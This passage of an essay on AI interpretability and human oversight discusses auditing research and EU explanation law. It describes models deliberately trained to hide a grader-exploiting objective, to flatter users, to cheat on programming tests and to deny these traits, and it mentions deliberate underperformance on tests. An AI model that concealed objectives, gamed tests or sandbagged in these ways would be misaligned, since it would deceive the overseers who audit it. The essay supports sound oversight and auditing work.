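The negative figure means that people who had explanations but never found out whether they were right did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone. It doesn't show that explanations made people worse, because it doesn't compare them with the same people working without explanations. The positive figure rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned people at random to feedback or no feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked several such differences and the pattern remained, but they call their analysis "by no means definitive".

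The idea is still plausible. An explanation shows what the model relied on, but people need to see outcomes to judge whether that was a good idea. Someone who has seen the apartment model overprice a few apartments with too many bathrooms knows to check how its formula handles bathrooms. Many real overseers rarely get such feedback. For example, a bank that refuses a loan applicant never learns whether she would have repaid.

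### Four teams and a hidden objective

These participants all judged one case at a time. An overseer of a language model may face the broader question of whether the model has a hidden tendency that nobody intended. Researchers at Anthropic turned this question into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in its training, even by exploiting the graders' flaws, and to conceal this objective. One invented flaw was that the graders scored recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it didn't belong.

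Four teams tried to discover the model's objective. The three that had its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

It is unclear whether the three teams won because they understood the model or because they had better tools. Among other methods, they used sparse autoencoders, which pick out readable patterns inside the network, and searched the training data, which included documents describing the graders' flaws. A team could learn about the flaws from such a document without any insight into how the network works. The losing team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered.

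The winners still understood what the model tends to do. Someone who can state its objective can predict that it will put chocolate in a savoury recipe, and so can answer the kind of what-if questions that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat as the test of understanding. But the game didn't require the winners to know the internal steps that produce this behaviour.

### Fifty-six models and an artificial investigator

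A human team can play such a game only once, because it then knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start each investigation afresh. The agent investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour appeared in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit to it.

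The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| a version of the model with its internal values pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| transcripts of 50 earlier test conversations, with summaries | 30.9% |
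| a helper that makes the model begin its replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools generate many varied samples of what the model writes when something pushes it out of its usual role. None of them looks inside the network. For example, a model trained to favour Anthropic's researchers tended to invent users who said they worked at Anthropic, and from this the agent could tell where to look.

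Tools that read or change internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models that had received the stronger training against confessing. In one case, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without a sparse autoencoder and in 8 with one. With two of the tools that only prompted the model, it found the bias in 15.

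Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at runs in which the agent failed even though a tool had turned up the right evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The autoencoder displayed patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent didn't see what they meant and kept asking general questions about puzzles. This bears on the question about the human teams because it shows that good tools don't guarantee success for an investigator who can't turn their output into a hypothesis.

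These results may not hold for tendencies that arise by accident. All the behaviours were planted by a short extra round of training, which can leave unusually clear traces, and the main results come from a single underlying model. A larger agent might also have interpreted the evidence better. In another game from 2025 that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, however, prompting was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

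### When the reader is another AI

AuditBench replaces the human investigator with an AI. Researchers had already used AI in a similar way on a smaller scale, because networks have so many parts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, based on text that made each neuron respond. Another copy of GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other text. The description's score measured how closely these predictions matched the real responses, with 1 being a perfect match. Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

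This is the same test as guessing the apartment model's predictions, with a program in place of the participant. It is cheap and applies the same standard to every description. But it measures whether GPT-4 can use the description, and a person might do better or worse. Later that year, Huang and colleagues applied a stricter test to the same descriptions and found high error rates even among those GPT-4 had been most confident in. Tigges and colleagues' more recent descriptions did much better, but they were also tested with a model as the reader.

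*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to a model's everyday mistakes rather than to single neurons. In one example, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function that returns random whole numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The program called the inputs "max" and "min". When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had misled it.

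An AI agent had run thousands of investigations like this, so the researchers had many edits with known effects. They asked another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, to read a conversation and predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools that translate a network's internal values into words or labelled patterns. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of models from OpenAI and Google.

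The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not how they were connected. One tool, which writes whole sentences about the network's internal state, stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. Even an accurate list of what is present in a network leaves out what depends on what, which the predictor needed to know. The finding covers only tools that read a network's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that change those values, such as switching parts off, because a predictor that could intervene might simply have run the experiment.

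They also trained models on the results of these experiments. The models got better at predicting how an edit would change their own behaviour, even with prompts from a source they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in words gave weaker and mixed results. As with Newton and the dice, a prediction can be correct even when the reason given for it is wrong.

### Trading completeness for conversation

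Some researchers want the AI to pass its understanding on to a person. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a language model talks with a person, works out what she already knows, and uses that to teach her about itself. They compare the model to a good teacher, whose success depends on what the student learns. They accept that such a conversation may give up completeness for interactivity, which lets the person ask about the part she needs.

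Meske, Brenne and colleagues make a related proposal for nurses and other professionals in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2026). Today, an explanation of a dosage change might report that age contributed +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. They want a language model to explain why the change makes medical sense for this patient, in terms a nurse would use. They developed the idea from the literature on explanation and from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. This is a reasonable way to find out what people want, but it doesn't test whether such explanations would improve their decisions.

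Answering "Why does this make sense?" is risky when the overseer needs to know why the system made its recommendation. A fluent language model can find a medical reason for almost any dose. If the system raised the dose because of a typing error in the patient's weight, a sensible-sounding reason would hide the error from the one person who could catch it. Meske and colleagues raise the problem of keeping such explanations faithful, and they see their proposal as a complement to existing methods.

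The more general objection is that an overseer who depends on an AI reader has to trust it. If she can't check the network herself, she may not be able to check the AI's account of it either, and asking a third AI raises the same problem. Kim and colleagues concede that their method is less suitable where the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive, because the teaching depends on the model's cooperation. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of studying a network's insides, and a confident AI reader seems likely to increase that risk.

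A surgeon who can't fully check a radiologist's report can still trust it because of the radiologist's record. Overseers could have similar grounds for trusting an AI that reads a learned system. Karvonen and colleagues didn't have to trust the investigating AI for their scores, because they got each score by running the edited prompt and counting the replies. A weaker investigator would have found fewer interesting cases, but the counts would still have been correct. An overseer could also plant faults and see how many the AI finds.

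These checks cover only the questions that somebody asked. An AI reader that never raises a certain possibility can still answer everything else correctly, and its record will look excellent. A human radiologist may have blind spots, but they are unlikely to match the scanner's, whereas an AI reader trained on much the same text as the network it reads might share that network's blind spots. The overseer therefore has to choose at least some of the questions without the AI reader's help, and she needs her own understanding to do so.

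### A refused phone contract

European law also gives people a right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because a credit agency had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of this phrase in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

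The Court held that the agency must explain to the customer the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It can't satisfy her right merely by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result.

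This means a bank couldn't simply send the sixteen numbers to the applicant with the answers 0, 1 and 1. It couldn't tell her "Approve if *a*" either, because it never applied that principle. But telling her that it would have approved her with *c* = 0 might be enough. The Court therefore required explanations to be both comprehensible and true, since it ruled out complete but unreadable accounts, and the words "actually applied" rule out readable ones that are made up.

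The judgment also allows someone other than the customer to receive a fuller account. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

### Articles 13, 14 and 86

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in lending, hiring and medicine. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information that is relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". That phrase includes both completeness and comprehensibility but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. Complete instructions are easier to provide than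 a complete account of the network, because they cover things such as the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
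- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

This is close to what the experimenters measure, and it treats understanding as an ability. An overseer who only feels that she understands the system doesn't meet the requirement, but Article 14 sets no score she has to reach. The apartment experiments suggest why that matters, since a company could show its overseers the whole formula in good faith and leave them less likely to catch a bad prediction. The article also refers to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so an AI reader may assist the overseer but can't replace her.

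Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right under data protection law covers decisions made automatically, while Article 86 also covers decisions in which an official or a bank clerk had the final say. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

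Articles 13 and 14 don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 may still apply. But it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, which is among the postponed rules, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027. Until then, a refused applicant can more safely rely on the right that the Court interpreted in 2025.
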